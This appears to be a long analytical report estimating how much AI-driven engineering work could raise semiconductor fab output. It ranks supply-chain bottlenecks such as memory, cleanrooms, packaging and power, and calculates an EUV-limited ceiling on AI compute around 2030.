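Engineers develop recipes mainly to maximise yield, and BCG argues that they often neglect speed. Some recipes contain redundant steps or run on outdated software. One fab produced over 10,000 fewer wafers a year because a group of deposition machines was poorly set up. AI engineers could examine every recipe on every machine, which a human team would hardly have time to do. But a film still takes time to grow, and a lithography machine still needs enough light to expose the wafer. The gain may therefore be only a few per cent at a machine that its maker and owner have already optimised.

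Fabs also use machine time on wafers they will never sell. After maintenance, engineers typically process and measure a few test wafers before resuming production. Abeer Singhal, whose company Sentient sells models of each machine's condition, suggested that such models could avoid excessive trial runs. He was speaking in a panel discussion published in Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, during the chip shortage of the early 2020s. McKinsey goes further and claims that continuous monitoring could eliminate wafers made only for quality checks. No one gives the share of machine time that test wafers take. If it is 3%, eliminating all of them would add 3.1% to output. But eliminating them would also remove a direct check on whether the fab's models were right.

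Rework means repeating a step that went wrong. In lithography, a fab can strip off a badly exposed coating and expose the wafer again, but this takes extra machine time. If 2% of exposures are repeats, preventing all of them adds about 2% to lithography capacity. Mistakes in etching usually can't be undone, so the fab has to scrap the wafer or accept damaged chips.

Finding a bad wafer early saves almost as much EUV capacity as preventing the damage. If a wafer needs 20 EUV passes, scrapping it at the end wastes all 20, while finding the fault after the fifth pass saves the other 15. Scrapping 2% of wafers at the end therefore wastes 2% of EUV capacity, compared with about 0.5% if the fab scraps them after five passes. Micron uses automatic image analysis at every stage of production to find such faults, but it doesn't publish the resulting gain in output.

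### Gains away from the limiting machine

Suppose every wafer must pass through lithography, etching and deposition, and the fab's machines can process 1,000 wafers a day in lithography, 1,100 in etching and 1,200 in deposition. Lithography limits its output to 1,000. Increasing deposition capacity by 10%, to 1,320, leaves output at 1,000. Increasing lithography capacity by 15%, to 1,150, raises output only to 1,100, because etching becomes the limit. To produce 1,150 a day, the fab must also increase etching capacity by about 4.5%.

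This is a reason to distrust gains measured on a single group of machines. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, makes the same point about claims that AI raises throughput by 3–5%, and adds that even greatly speeding up a computing task may not make the fab faster. Nvidia, TSMC and the software company Synopsys reported that they had sped up some mask calculations by 40 to 60 times. Masks then take less time to prepare, but a lithography machine still exposes the same number of wafers an hour.

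Identifying the limiting machine is harder in practice than in the example. Rahman and colleagues followed 22 lots through a Seagate production line for two months in 2025. The worst delays were at first at steps that deposit insulating films, and later at inspection steps. They calculated that halving the wait at the worst step would cut average cycle time by 7.2%, and halving it at the worst five would cut it by about 19%. They did not test this on the line, and they measured delay, which does not always identify the machine that limits output.

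Human engineers are scarce, so fabs send them to the worst bottleneck first. Cheap cognitive AI labour could work on every machine at once, including those that would become the next bottleneck. In the three-machine example, it could easily improve etching along with lithography. But unless robots can do repairs, the fab must still decide where to send its technicians.

TSMC is also shifting capacity to the chips customers most want. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that the company was raising productivity in all its fabs to get more wafers, and converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips. He gave no percentage for the productivity gain. Conversion can quickly raise the output of AI processors, but it reduces capacity for other chips, so forecasters should not add it to the gain from better labour.

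### Yield on new and mature processes

Yield has the largest theoretical room for improvement at a leading fab, and the amount depends on the age of the process. The simplest model assumes that fatal defects fall at random across the wafer:

**die yield = e^(−A × D)**

A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The following table shows what happens when engineers halve the number of defects for a die of 8 cm², which is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

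| Process | Defects per cm² | Yield before | Yield after halving defects | Extra good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.10 | 45% | 67% | 49% |
| Mature | 0.03 | 79% | 89% | 13% |

The defect densities are illustrative. Actual yields of AI processors are often higher than this formula implies, because designers include spare circuits and can sell a die with a few of them disabled. Even so, the two rows show that the same proportional improvement gives much less extra output on a mature process. It is probably also harder to achieve there, since engineers have already removed the most obvious causes of defects.

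Part of the large gain on a new process would happen without AI, because human engineers would also raise yield over time. Suppose they would take a year to raise yield steadily from 50% to 80%, and AI helps them do it in eight months. Average yield over that year is then 70% instead of 65%, which means about 8% more good chips. There is no gain in the second year unless AI also reaches a higher final yield. For the benefit to continue, AI labour would have to speed up yield improvement on each new node.

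### Why yield learning needs real wafers

Making a chip takes about 1,500 steps, according to Micron. If each step succeeded 99.99% of the time, independently of the others, only 86% of chips would survive all of them. In practice, steps also affect one another. A film that is slightly too thick may cause no trouble until an etching step weeks later fails to cut through it. More than a million pairs of steps could interact in this way, and some faults involve three or more steps.

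A simulation can cover only interactions whose physics someone understands and has measured. It needs data from real wafers to set its parameters, and it cannot include a contaminant that nobody knows is there. AI might build far better simulations, but it would have to test them against production. AI also cannot analyse a signal that the fab's sensors do not record.

Rare defects are a separate problem because there may be too few failures to study. If a fault ruins one die in 10,000, a fab must make about 30,000 dies, or 500 wafers at 60 dies per wafer, to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. To show reliably that a remedy has cut a particular loss from 1% of dies to 0.5%, engineers need roughly 4,700 dies made the old way and 4,700 made the new way, or nearly 80 wafers of each. Better inspection can reduce these numbers, since an image of the defect contains more information than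 a failed chip.

Scott Tenenbaum, a professor at SUNY Polytechnic Institute, told the Semiconductor Engineering panel that AI finds patterns in large datasets well but handles one-off events poorly, and that these can be just as costly. He was describing the machine learning of several years ago. A system that can reason about physics and propose a test might handle a one-off failure much better, but it would still have to run the test.

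Every full test takes months. Wang cites the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2021 estimate that making a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. A team that waits for each test's result before starting the next can therefore complete about three or four a year. Epoch AI assumes another ten weeks between the fab and the sale of an accelerator, which brings the total to 24–30 weeks from bare wafer to sold product. An improvement made to one of the earliest steps on 1 January would not increase sales until about the middle of the year.

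AI can shorten the analysis between trials, but the gain may be small. If a wafer takes 16 weeks to process and people need two weeks to interpret the results, instant interpretation would raise the number of successive trials from 2.9 to 3.25 a year, or by 12%. Choosing better trials could help more. An AI that found a cause in three attempts instead of six would halve the time. Engineers also avoid waiting for the full cycle by inspecting wafers partway through, running only the steps under suspicion and testing many variations in parallel. AI labour could do all of this on a larger scale, but only with as many wafers and as much machine time as the fab is willing to give up.

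AI labour could also get test wafers through the fab sooner. On the Seagate line that Rahman and colleagues studied, processing was only 20% of the cycle time. Queues made up another 29%, and the rest was transport, loading, holds, rework and other delays. If an advanced fab had the same proportions, a test lot with none of these delays could finish in about three weeks instead of 16. A fab can do this for only a few lots at a time, because each lot that jumps the queue delays the others. Speeding up the experiments may therefore reduce output now in return for a higher yield later.

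Formal approval adds more time. McKinsey says that review boards take nine to 12 months to approve a process change, and that AI could cut this by up to 20%, or about two months. Porsche Consulting estimates that virtual testing could shorten the introduction of a new product from 51 months to 32, but says that physical tests remain indispensable and that stress tests often last thousands of hours. Better analysis would not shorten a 2,000-hour stress test, which takes 12 weeks. But fabs choose to be cautious in some cases. Bill Pierson of the database supplier KX told the Semiconductor Engineering panel that a fab with high yields sees little reason to change anything. A fab that trusted its AI might accept changes on less evidence.

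### Two worked examples

The table below applies the formula to a leading fab and a lagging one. The leading fab makes large AI processors on a fairly mature process, and its EUV machines limit its output. The lagging fab makes small, simple chips on an old process, and its older lithography machines limit its output. The 90% uptime is Patel's figure for EUV, and the 75% follows from BCG's benchmark. The other starting values are assumptions, because fabs do not publish them.

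| | Leading fab today | Leading fab with AI labour | Lagging fab today | Lagging fab after catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time up | 90% | 93% | 75% | 90% |
| Time busy | 95% | 96.5% | 88% | 95% |
| Speed | 97% | 97.9% | 95% | 97% |
| Product share | 96% | 97.2% | 94% | 96% |
| Yield | 80% | 84.4% | 90% | 92.2% |
| Share of maximum output | 64% | 72% | 53% | 73% |
| Gain in output | | 13% | | 38% |

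For the leading fab, I assume that AI labour removes 30% of each loss of machine time, based on McKinsey's figure for downtime, and 22% of the yield loss, based on Micron's figure for product waste. Applying the 30% to idle time, speed and product share is generous, given Infineon's result on scheduling. For the lagging fab, I assume that it matches the leader's present machine performance and removes the same 22% of its yield loss. If it closed only half of each gap, its output would rise by 18%. When new machines took 18 to 36 months to arrive, John Behnke of Inficon, which sells fab software, predicted on the Semiconductor Engineering panel that fabs would collectively make 20–40% more product. An increase of that size is plausible for a badly run fab with plenty of orders, but not for one that starts where the leading fab does.

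If the leading fab were early in a new process, with a yield of 50%, removing 22% of the yield loss would raise yield to 61% and the total gain to 31%. Part of that gain would be temporary, for the reason given above.

AI much better than today's might remove more than 30% of the losses. If it removed half of every loss at the leading fab on the mature process, output would rise by 26%. Removing all of them would raise output by 57%, but this would require machines that never needed cleaning and wafers with no fatal defects. At a capital share of 0.8, the 13% gain corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.36, and the 26% gain to 0.51. Both are in or near the range of 0.3 to 0.5 that Oberfield and Raval found for a typical plant using a quite different method. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the gains depend on assumptions about the size of the losses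 and the share that AI can remove.

A forecaster could reasonably assume that a leading fab on a mature process can raise output by 10–25% over a year or two. The lower half of that range is more likely if AI has no robots to do the repairs. A forecast of AI compute should include the lagging fab's 38% only if that fab makes a part that AI systems are short of.

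## Finding the stage that limits output

Better labour might add 10–25% to the output of a leading fab, but the world gets more AI chips only if that fab is at the limiting stage. A forecaster has to work out which stage limits output today, and which will limit it once AI labour and new equipment have taken effect.

### A procedure for ranking the stages

The first step is to express every stage's capacity in the same unit. Gigawatts of finished accelerators a year work well, because Patel's figures include the number of wafers needed for each gigawatt. A chipmaker that can allocate 110,000 3 nm wafers a month to AI can supply 1.32 million a year, enough for 24 gigawatts of Rubin. Those 24 gigawatts also need about 4.1 million DRAM wafers.

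The next step is to judge each stage on four measures. Spare capacity is how much more the stage could supply to AI with its present equipment, including capacity now used for phones and PCs. Labour content is the amount of skilled work in the stage, a rough guide to how much output AI labour could add without new machines. The time needed to add capacity determines how long a shortage can last. The number of suppliers matters because one may expand when another won't, and because a fire at a sole supplier would cut off all its customers.

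Adding these measures into a single score would be a mistake, because a stage with no spare capacity limits output however well it does on the others. Spare capacity shows which stage limits output today. Labour content helps to predict which stage will limit it after a year or so of AI labour, and the time to add capacity and the number of suppliers help to predict which will limit it after several years.

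Capacities in the example below are in gigawatts a year. The starting capacities and the effect of new plants are invented. AI labour adds 13% to logic capacity, as estimated above for a leading fab, and an assumed 10% to memory and 25% to packaging. New plants then multiply logic capacity by 1.5, memory by 2 and packaging by 3.

| Stage | Today | After a year of AI labour | After three years, with new plants |
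|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 24 | 27 | 41 |
| Memory | 21 | 23 | 46 |
| Advanced packaging | 20 | 25 | 75 |
| Finished accelerators | 20 | 23 | 41 |

Packaging limits output today, memory limits it after a year, and logic limits it after three years. A 25% gain in packaging raises output by only 15%, because memory then runs short. Chipmakers take some trouble to check that other stages can keep up before they expand one. According to Patel, when Nvidia asked TSMC for more wafers, TSMC checked that the makers of circuit boards and memory could also supply Nvidia.

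### How the limit has moved since 2023

Advanced packaging was the limit in 2023, when TSMC could not assemble enough accelerators on its CoWoS lines. In 2024 and 2025 the limit moved to electric power and data centres. By 2026 it had moved back to the chips, and the industry was short of logic wafers, memory and cleanroom space.

Patel attributes these moves to how long each supply chain takes to grow. CoWoS, power and data centres had to expand from a small base, but all are much simpler than a fab. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. Chipmakers met the demand for AI wafers partly by taking capacity from phones and PCs, which used to account for most of the industry. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, so less phone and PC capacity is left to take.

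CoWoS limited output in 2023, but within about a year it no longer did. Shortages attract investment, so stages that can expand quickly soon catch up with demand. The lasting limit is more likely to be the stage that takes longest to expand, even if it has spare capacity today. Patel expects that to be ASML's EUV machines from 2028 or 2029.

### Chip design and masks

Design is almost entirely cognitive work, so AI labour could expand capacity more easily there than at any other stage. A fab can print a finished design on any number of wafers, so design affects how good the chips are and when a new generation arrives, but hardly affects how many the industry can make.

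Demand for masks depends more on the number of designs than on the number of chips. A fab can use the same set of about 70 masks for many wafers, so doubling the output of one product requires perhaps one or two extra copies of the set. But if AI designers produced ten times as many designs, mask makers would need to supply about ten times as many masks. Only a few companies make the machines that write and inspect masks. Masks could therefore limit the variety of chips well before they limit the total number.

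### Packaging and test

The industry calls wafer fabrication the front end, and cutting, packaging and testing the back end. The back end often accounts for 20–25% of manufacturing cost, according to McKinsey's *How back-end automation can be game changing for chipmakers*, and it is much less automated than the front end. Operators still spend a lot of time visually inspecting items such as bonded wires, moulds and burn-in boards.

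That leaves more for AI to improve. McKinsey says an effective overhaul can raise throughput by 20–30% over 12 to 18 months with almost no net capital spending. In one case, better test settings cut test time by 13%, which would let the same testers handle 15% more chips. In a pilot elsewhere, predictive maintenance cut downtime by 40%.

These figures probably overstate what AI could add to a CoWoS line. McKinsey sells such overhauls, doesn't say how many plants it worked with, and was writing as the pandemic shortages eased. Many of its examples come from conventional packaging, where a plant may start from a low baseline. TSMC's newest packaging lines presumably have fewer easy gains left.

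If the overhaul cuts back-end costs by 20%, McKinsey's figure for unit production costs, it saves only 4–5% of the total cost of making a chip. But it could raise the number of chips by as much as 30% if packaging or testing limits output.

Faster testing can also miss faults that appear later. Patel estimates that about 15% of Blackwell accelerators, the Nvidia generation before Rubin, need attention after installation. Some only need to be plugged in again, but others have to go back to Nvidia or its partners. Longer factory tests might catch more of these faults, but they would use more tester time. AI engineers could help decide which tests are worth running.

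In October 2026, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that demand for CoWoS remained strong and that the company would ensure enough capacity to meet it, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Customers can also use Intel's EMIB, which joins dies through small silicon bridges. TSMC's chief executive, Wei, conceded that rivals can compete on cost in some cases but said that CoWoS was still customers' first choice, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

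However, a new packaging plant can take almost as long to build as a memory fab. SK Hynix planned to start work in April 2026 on a $13 billion plant for packaging and testing HBM and to finish it at the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026). That is about 20 months, compared with the two years Patel allows for a memory fab. Packaging has an advantage mainly because it needs no EUV machines and AI labour can get more out of existing lines.

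### Logic wafers

TSMC is much less reassuring about wafers than about packaging. Wei said in October 2026 that the gap between supply and demand for AI was still large, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026). Patel says that when Google asked for more wafers earlier, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026 and told it to plan for 2027.

Switching to another supplier would not help much. Samsung, which also makes logic chips for other companies, expects 2027 demand to far exceed its capacity for all processes at 8 nm and below (이, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망*). Samsung has an interest in appearing busy, but its forecast gives no sign of much idle advanced capacity.

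TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. It is also adding three 3 nm fabs around the world and a fourth in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028. In Arizona, it has finished the building for its second fab and is installing the machines, but 聯合新聞網 reports that volume production will not start until the third quarter of 2027. TSMC therefore needs most of a year after finishing a building before it can sell wafers from it.

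### Memory

The memory makers have repeatedly pushed back when they expect the shortage to end. In October 2025, SK Hynix said its HBM, other DRAM and flash memory were "virtually sold out" through 2026 (The Korea Times, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*, 2025). At the time, it expected HBM to remain tight through 2027 (The Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix*, 2025). In March 2026, Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent, SK Group, said the memory shortage would last another four to five years.

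SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told Reuters in July that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history. He expected demand to exceed his company's capacity beyond 2030, according to CNA's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027* (2026). In October the company forecast a shortage through 2030 because manufacturing is difficult and fabs take time to build, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

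Samsung is a little more cautious. It has sold all its HBM for 2027 but expects the market to stay tight only through 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). Micron said on its September 2026 earnings call that it expects the market to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and that it cannot see when supply and demand will balance, even with the cleanrooms the industry plans to build (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%，看不到供需平衡拐点*).

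These companies have a reason to predict a long shortage. Samsung's shares fell by as much as 6.2% on the morning of its results, and a Morningstar analyst told the Khaleej Times that the likely cause was Samsung's less bullish view of how long the shortage would last. Contracts are better evidence than forecasts, because customers lose money if they are wrong about the shortage. Micron has signed 26 agreements that require customers to pay whether or not they take the chips. Those customers have committed $32 billion in financial support, mostly as cash deposits, and buyers have already reserved more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output.

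SK Hynix has agreements with 14 large customers, typically for five years, with prices that follow the market within an agreed range. These agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). The Khaleej Times reports a much stronger claim by SK Hynix, that its DRAM and HBM are sold out through 2029. Both could be true if "sold out" includes orders outside the long-term agreements. The contracted share is the safer basis for a forecast.

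AI companies could still take memory from other buyers, but each bit of HBM would displace about four bits of ordinary DRAM, because a wafer of HBM holds about a quarter as many bits. Patel says an iPhone contains about 12 gigabytes of DRAM, so making the 80 gigabytes of HBM in one H100 would displace the memory for about 27 iPhones. Consumer devices still account for more than half of memory demand, and Patel expects annual smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. Most of the lost sales would be of cheap phones, which contain less memory.

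In March, Chey put the industry's wafer supply at more than 20% below demand. If supply is 80% of demand, a 10% increase in output would close two-fifths of the gap and a 25% increase would close all of it. The estimates above suggest AI labour could raise a leading logic fab's output by those amounts, but memory fabs may differ, and demand will keep growing while engineers make the improvements. Even so, better labour in existing memory fabs would probably have been worth more in 2026 than the same labour almost anywhere else in the chain.

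### What prices can show

Memory is very profitable. SK Hynix, which makes memory, kept 80% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, while TSMC, which makes logic chips, kept 58.7%. Micron, another memory maker, had a gross margin of 87%, which is calculated before subtracting research and administrative costs. These margins do not by themselves show that memory faces a harder physical limit than logic.

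But prices also depend on what companies choose to charge and build. According to Patel, TSMC has held its prices steady while memory makers have raised theirs sharply. Memory makers had lost money in 2023 and stopped building new fabs, so part of the shortage comes from a business decision made several years ago. Ganglani reports that SK Hynix will spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026. That is less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter alone, and it plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders. SK Hynix clearly isn't short of money, but it may be unable to turn more money into capacity quickly, or it may be afraid of building too much. We can't tell which from the price of memory.

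For the same reason, slower price rises would not prove that the shortage is over. The Khaleej Times attributes the recent slowdown to the spread of long-term contracts and weaker demand from phone and PC makers, who cannot afford the higher prices. Micron's consumer business was its only unit to ship less memory in the latest quarter, yet that unit's margin rose to 88%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

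Comparing the prices of two products that share a stage is more useful. HBM and ordinary DRAM both need DRAM wafers, but HBM also needs equipment to stack the chips. If the stacking equipment were the limit, HBM should be more profitable than ordinary DRAM. Micron says higher HBM prices for 2027 have narrowed the gap between the two products' margins, which implies ordinary DRAM had been more profitable. This suggests DRAM wafers are scarcer than stacking capacity, although HBM prices may have lagged because companies agree them well in advance.

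### Cleanroom space

Every machine that processes wafers has to stand in a cleanroom. Patel calls cleanrooms the biggest bottleneck in 2026 and 2027 because memory makers have nowhere to put more machines. He says these companies waited three to six months after prices rose to start building again, and that significant new space will not be ready until late 2027 or 2028.

Micron's budget supports his view. Most of its planned increase in capital spending for fiscal 2027 is for construction, mainly to speed up work on cleanroom space that will be available in late 2028 and beyond, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). If Micron had large empty cleanrooms, it would presumably spend more of the increase on machines. Samsung says that its extra investment in 2027 will add little to output in 2028, because of the time between starting a fab and producing wafers.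 But 이 reports that Samsung also blames longer waits for machines and the larger dies of next-generation HBM. New cleanrooms would therefore not solve the whole problem.

Some companies have found space sooner. Micron bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips. SK Hynix expects its M15X fab to reach full capacity by the end of 2026 and the first phase of its Yongin site to be fully operational in 2027. Cognitive AI might help by fitting more machines into an existing building or planning a conversion, but adding a cleanroom is mostly physical work.

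### Key materials

Fabs can usually buy more silicon, gases and chemicals, but labour cannot replace a missing material. For example, fabs use helium to cool wafers, and much of the world's supply comes from a few places. In *SK Hynix boss says the memory chip shortage is going to last*, Maruccia mentions a drone strike on a helium facility in Qatar as a threat to chip production. Materials are therefore more likely to interrupt production suddenly than to limit its growth year after year.

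Chey's estimate of a 20% shortfall in wafers could be read as an exception. Maruccia takes it to mean blank silicon wafers, which would make a raw material the limit for every chipmaker. Tom's Hardware connects it with the memory makers' efforts to expand their own capacity. The second reading fits better, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have since blamed fabs, cleanrooms and machines and have not mentioned a shortage of blank silicon.

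### Chips or electric power

Analysts disagree about whether chips are the limit again. Patel says they are, while DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, argued in June 2026 that electric power was the binding limit.

Patel's main argument is that data centres can get power in many ways. Only three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, but he counts 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generating equipment, including ship engines and turbines based on aircraft engines. Data centres can also use fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Some of these options cost up to $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with about $1,500 for the best turbines, but AI companies can afford the difference. If an H100 and its share of the server need 1.4 kilowatts, the extra $2,000 per kilowatt comes to $2,800, which over five years adds about 6 cents an hour to a total cost of about $1.40 an hour.

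Some evidence supports the other side, and part of it comes from Patel. He says that delays in building data centres are why several cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, have fallen short of the capacity they had promised. Ganglani lists bottlenecks in data-centre construction among the reasons AI shares fell in the second half of 2026. Labour is also short. A 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At the same ratio, the 20 gigawatts that Patel expects America to add in 2026 would need about 83,000. Patel accepts that labour is a very large constraint, but he expects builders to reduce it by having factories assemble whole rows of servers with their power and cooling.

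Part of the disagreement may be about timing, since a late power connection only delays the use of chips that already exist. Power could hold up many data centres in mid-2026 even if Patel is right that chips will limit total compute by 2030.

For total compute in a given year, three kinds of evidence would help to separate the two views:

- If power is the limit, finished accelerators should pile up in warehouses while buyers postpone deliveries. If chips are the limit, data centres with power should have empty space. Patel says that Google had to install many Nvidia chips because it could not get enough of its own made to fill its data centres.
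- Scarce power gives owners a reason to replace old chips with new ones that do more work per watt. AI companies are instead leasing H100s for another two to three years at prices well above their cost, which suggests a shortage of chips. However, some older buildings can't supply or cool the newest racks, so the old chips might stay there anyway.
- Buyers who expect to lack power should hesitate to order chips. Micron's customers have paid deposits and signed agreements that run as late as 2031. TSMC sent a team to the United States to look at data-centre construction and power supplies, and Wei said the feedback was good and the cloud companies were ready, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026).

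Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell chips. But TSMC would lose a great deal by building fabs for customers who could not use the chips, so it had good reason to check that they could. On balance, chips seem to have limited total compute in late 2026, with power and construction delaying particular sites. Reports of accelerators in storage, or of customers trying to get out of memory contracts, would be a reason to change that judgement.

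If data centres limit the growth of compute, robots that can run cables and fit pipes would help directly, and cognitive AI could speed up planning and permit applications. If chips are the limit, the same work would only make data centres run out of chips to install sooner.

### The ranking in late 2026

The table lists the stages from most to least constrained. Cleanroom space comes first because it limits both memory and logic. Packaging and test rank below wafers because they use simpler machines and rely more on labour, and because customers have more suppliers to choose from. Design comes last because AI can do nearly all of it without new factories. The entries for test, materials, masks and design are rough judgements.

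| Stage | Spare capacity | Labour content | Time to add capacity | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom space | Almost none for memory | High during construction, mostly physical | Two to three years | Chipmakers and specialist builders |
| Memory and HBM | None, except what AI can take from phones and PCs | Low | About two years, if a new fab is needed | Three main ones |
| Logic wafers | Very little, though TSMC can convert some older lines | Low | Two to three years | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind |
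| Advanced packaging | Little, but TSMC promises enough | Moderate | Up to two years | TSMC, Intel and packaging contractors |
| Test | Some, through shorter tests | Moderate | About a year | Many contractors, but few makers of testers |
| Key materials | Usually enough, but open to sudden shocks | Low | Varies widely | Few for some gases and chemicals |
| Masks | Probably enough unless designs multiply | Moderate | One to two years | Chipmakers' own mask shops and a few specialists |
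| Chip design | Grows with AI labour | Very high, almost all cognitive | Weeks to months | Many designers, three main software suppliers |

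## Counting the compute that lithography machines allow

The shortage of cleanrooms should ease as chipmakers finish the buildings now under construction. Patel expects EUV machines to become the limit after that, in 2028 or 2029. Each machine can expose a limited number of wafers an hour, so counting exposures gives an upper limit on the AI computing capacity the world can produce in a year. In March 2026, Patel put this limit at about 200 gigawatts a year by 2030.

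### From wafers to gigawatts

The unit in the calculation is one gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin systems.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EUV passes for 3 nm wafers | 55,000 wafers × 20 passes | 1.1 million |
| EUV passes for 6,000 5 nm wafers and 170,000 memory wafers | Total less the line above | 0.9 million |
| EUV passes per gigawatt | | 2 million |
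| Passes per machine per year | 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% | 591,000 |
| Machines needed to make a gigawatt a year | 2 million ÷ 591,000 | 3.4, rounded up to 3.5 |
| Machines at the end of 2030 | 250–300 at the start of 2026, plus about 430 | About 700 |
| Ceiling if all of them serve AI | 700 ÷ 3.5 | 200 gigawatts a year |

The figure of 430 new machines comes from Patel's forecast that ASML will make 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 in 2030, assuming output rises evenly between 2027 and 2030. The variations below start from the unrounded ceiling of 207 gigawatts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which is about a quarter of that ceiling.

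Memory uses nearly two-fifths of the total EUV capacity. Even if every 5 nm wafer needed 20 passes, those wafers would account for only 120,000 of the 0.9 million passes, leaving 780,000 for memory, or about 4.6 per memory wafer. Memory's share is large because a gigawatt needs so many memory wafers, even though each one needs far fewer passes than a logic wafer.

The calculation also treats machines shipped in 2030 as running all year. A machine shipped in December 2030 would expose no wafers that year, because reassembly at the customer's site takes many months. The machines that can run all year are roughly those shipped by the end of 2029. Patel's forecast implies about 605 of them, which lowers the ceiling for 2030 to 179 gigawatts.

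### Why assume 75 wafers an hour?

ASML rates its machines much higher than 75 wafers an hour. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), the current NXE:3800E can process 230 wafers an hour, and the NXE:3800F, due in early 2027, can process 260. If all 700 machines ran at 230, the ceiling would be 635 gigawatts. Patel does not explain his lower figure, but the age of the machines, the amount of light each wafer needs and lost machine time could together account for it.

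Many installed machines are older and slower. Patel says the capabilities of EUV machines, especially throughput, have more than doubled since the early models, and that he ignored these improvements to keep the calculation simple.

The dose, or light energy per square centimetre, probably matters more. A rating assumes a set dose, but chipmakers often use more light to print fine features reliably. We can estimate the effect from ASML's plans for a stronger light source. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt source and expects it to allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). At 230 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 15.7 seconds, and at 330 it takes 10.9. If the slower machine has a 500-watt source, Patel's figure for today, and the two machines differ only in their light, then doubling the power halves the exposure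 time and saves 4.7 seconds. Exposure would therefore take about 9.5 seconds at 500 watts, and moving and aligning the wafer would take the other 6.2.

Exposure time rises in proportion to the dose, which gives the following rough throughputs.

| Dose | Wafers an hour at 500 W | Wafers an hour at 1,000 W | Gain from doubling the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated dose | 230 | 330 | 43% |
| Twice the rated dose | 143 | 230 | 61% |
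| Three times the rated dose | 104 | 176 | 70% |

If the future machine also moves wafers faster, the light itself contributes less than this.

Now suppose that half of today's machines are rated at 230 and the other half are half as fast, for an average of about 172. Using twice the rated dose would cut that to 107. Idle time, slow recipes and test wafers, at the values assumed earlier for a leading fab, would cut it further to 95. At three times the rated dose, with the same losses, the average would be 69. So 75 is a believable average for 2026 if chipmakers typically use two to three times the rated dose. Checking this directly would require a chipmaker's count of its EUV passes and machines, which chipmakers don't publish.

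The same figure is probably too low for 2030, because nearly two-thirds of the machines in use by then will have shipped in 2026 or later. If ASML follows its current plans and its new machines are rated at 260 from 2027, the average rating rises by about 30%. Raising Patel's 75 wafers an hour by the same proportion gives 98, and a ceiling of about 270 gigawatts for 700 machines.

### Which inputs matter most

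The table varies one input at a time and leaves the others at Patel's values. The ranges are judgements about what is plausible for 2030.

| Input | Patel's value | Range | Ceiling (gigawatts a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of EUV capacity serving AI | 100% | 25–75% | 52–155 |
| Average wafers an hour | 75 | 60–150 | 166–414 |
| Number of machines | 700 | 605–910 | 179–269 |
| EUV passes per 3 nm wafer | 20 | 25–15 | 182–240 |
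| EUV passes per memory wafer | About 4.6 | 7–4 | 172–218 |
| Time up | 90% | 85–95% | 195–218 |

The share of machines serving AI could lower the estimate more than any other assumption. The 250–300 machines in use at the start of 2026 could make enough Rubin chips for 74–89 gigawatts a year if they all served AI, while Patel expects America to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out other countries and many of those data centres will use older chips. Even so, AI probably uses well under half of the world's EUV capacity. To reach 200 gigawatts in 2030, the industry would need about 2.5 times as many machines and would have to stop using them for nearly everything else, including new phone processors and much ordinary memory.

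Throughput has the largest effect on the high side, because nobody outside the chipmakers knows how far real machines fall short of their ratings.

Cutting the passes on a 3 nm wafer by a quarter, from 20 to 15, reduces the passes per gigawatt by only 14%, because some of those passes are on memory and 5 nm wafers. In StatementDog's transcript of ASML's July 2026 earnings call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that memory makers were replacing several exposures on older machines with a single EUV exposure. This saves them money but adds to the demand for EUV. If memory wafers came to need seven passes each, a gigawatt would take about 20% more machine time.

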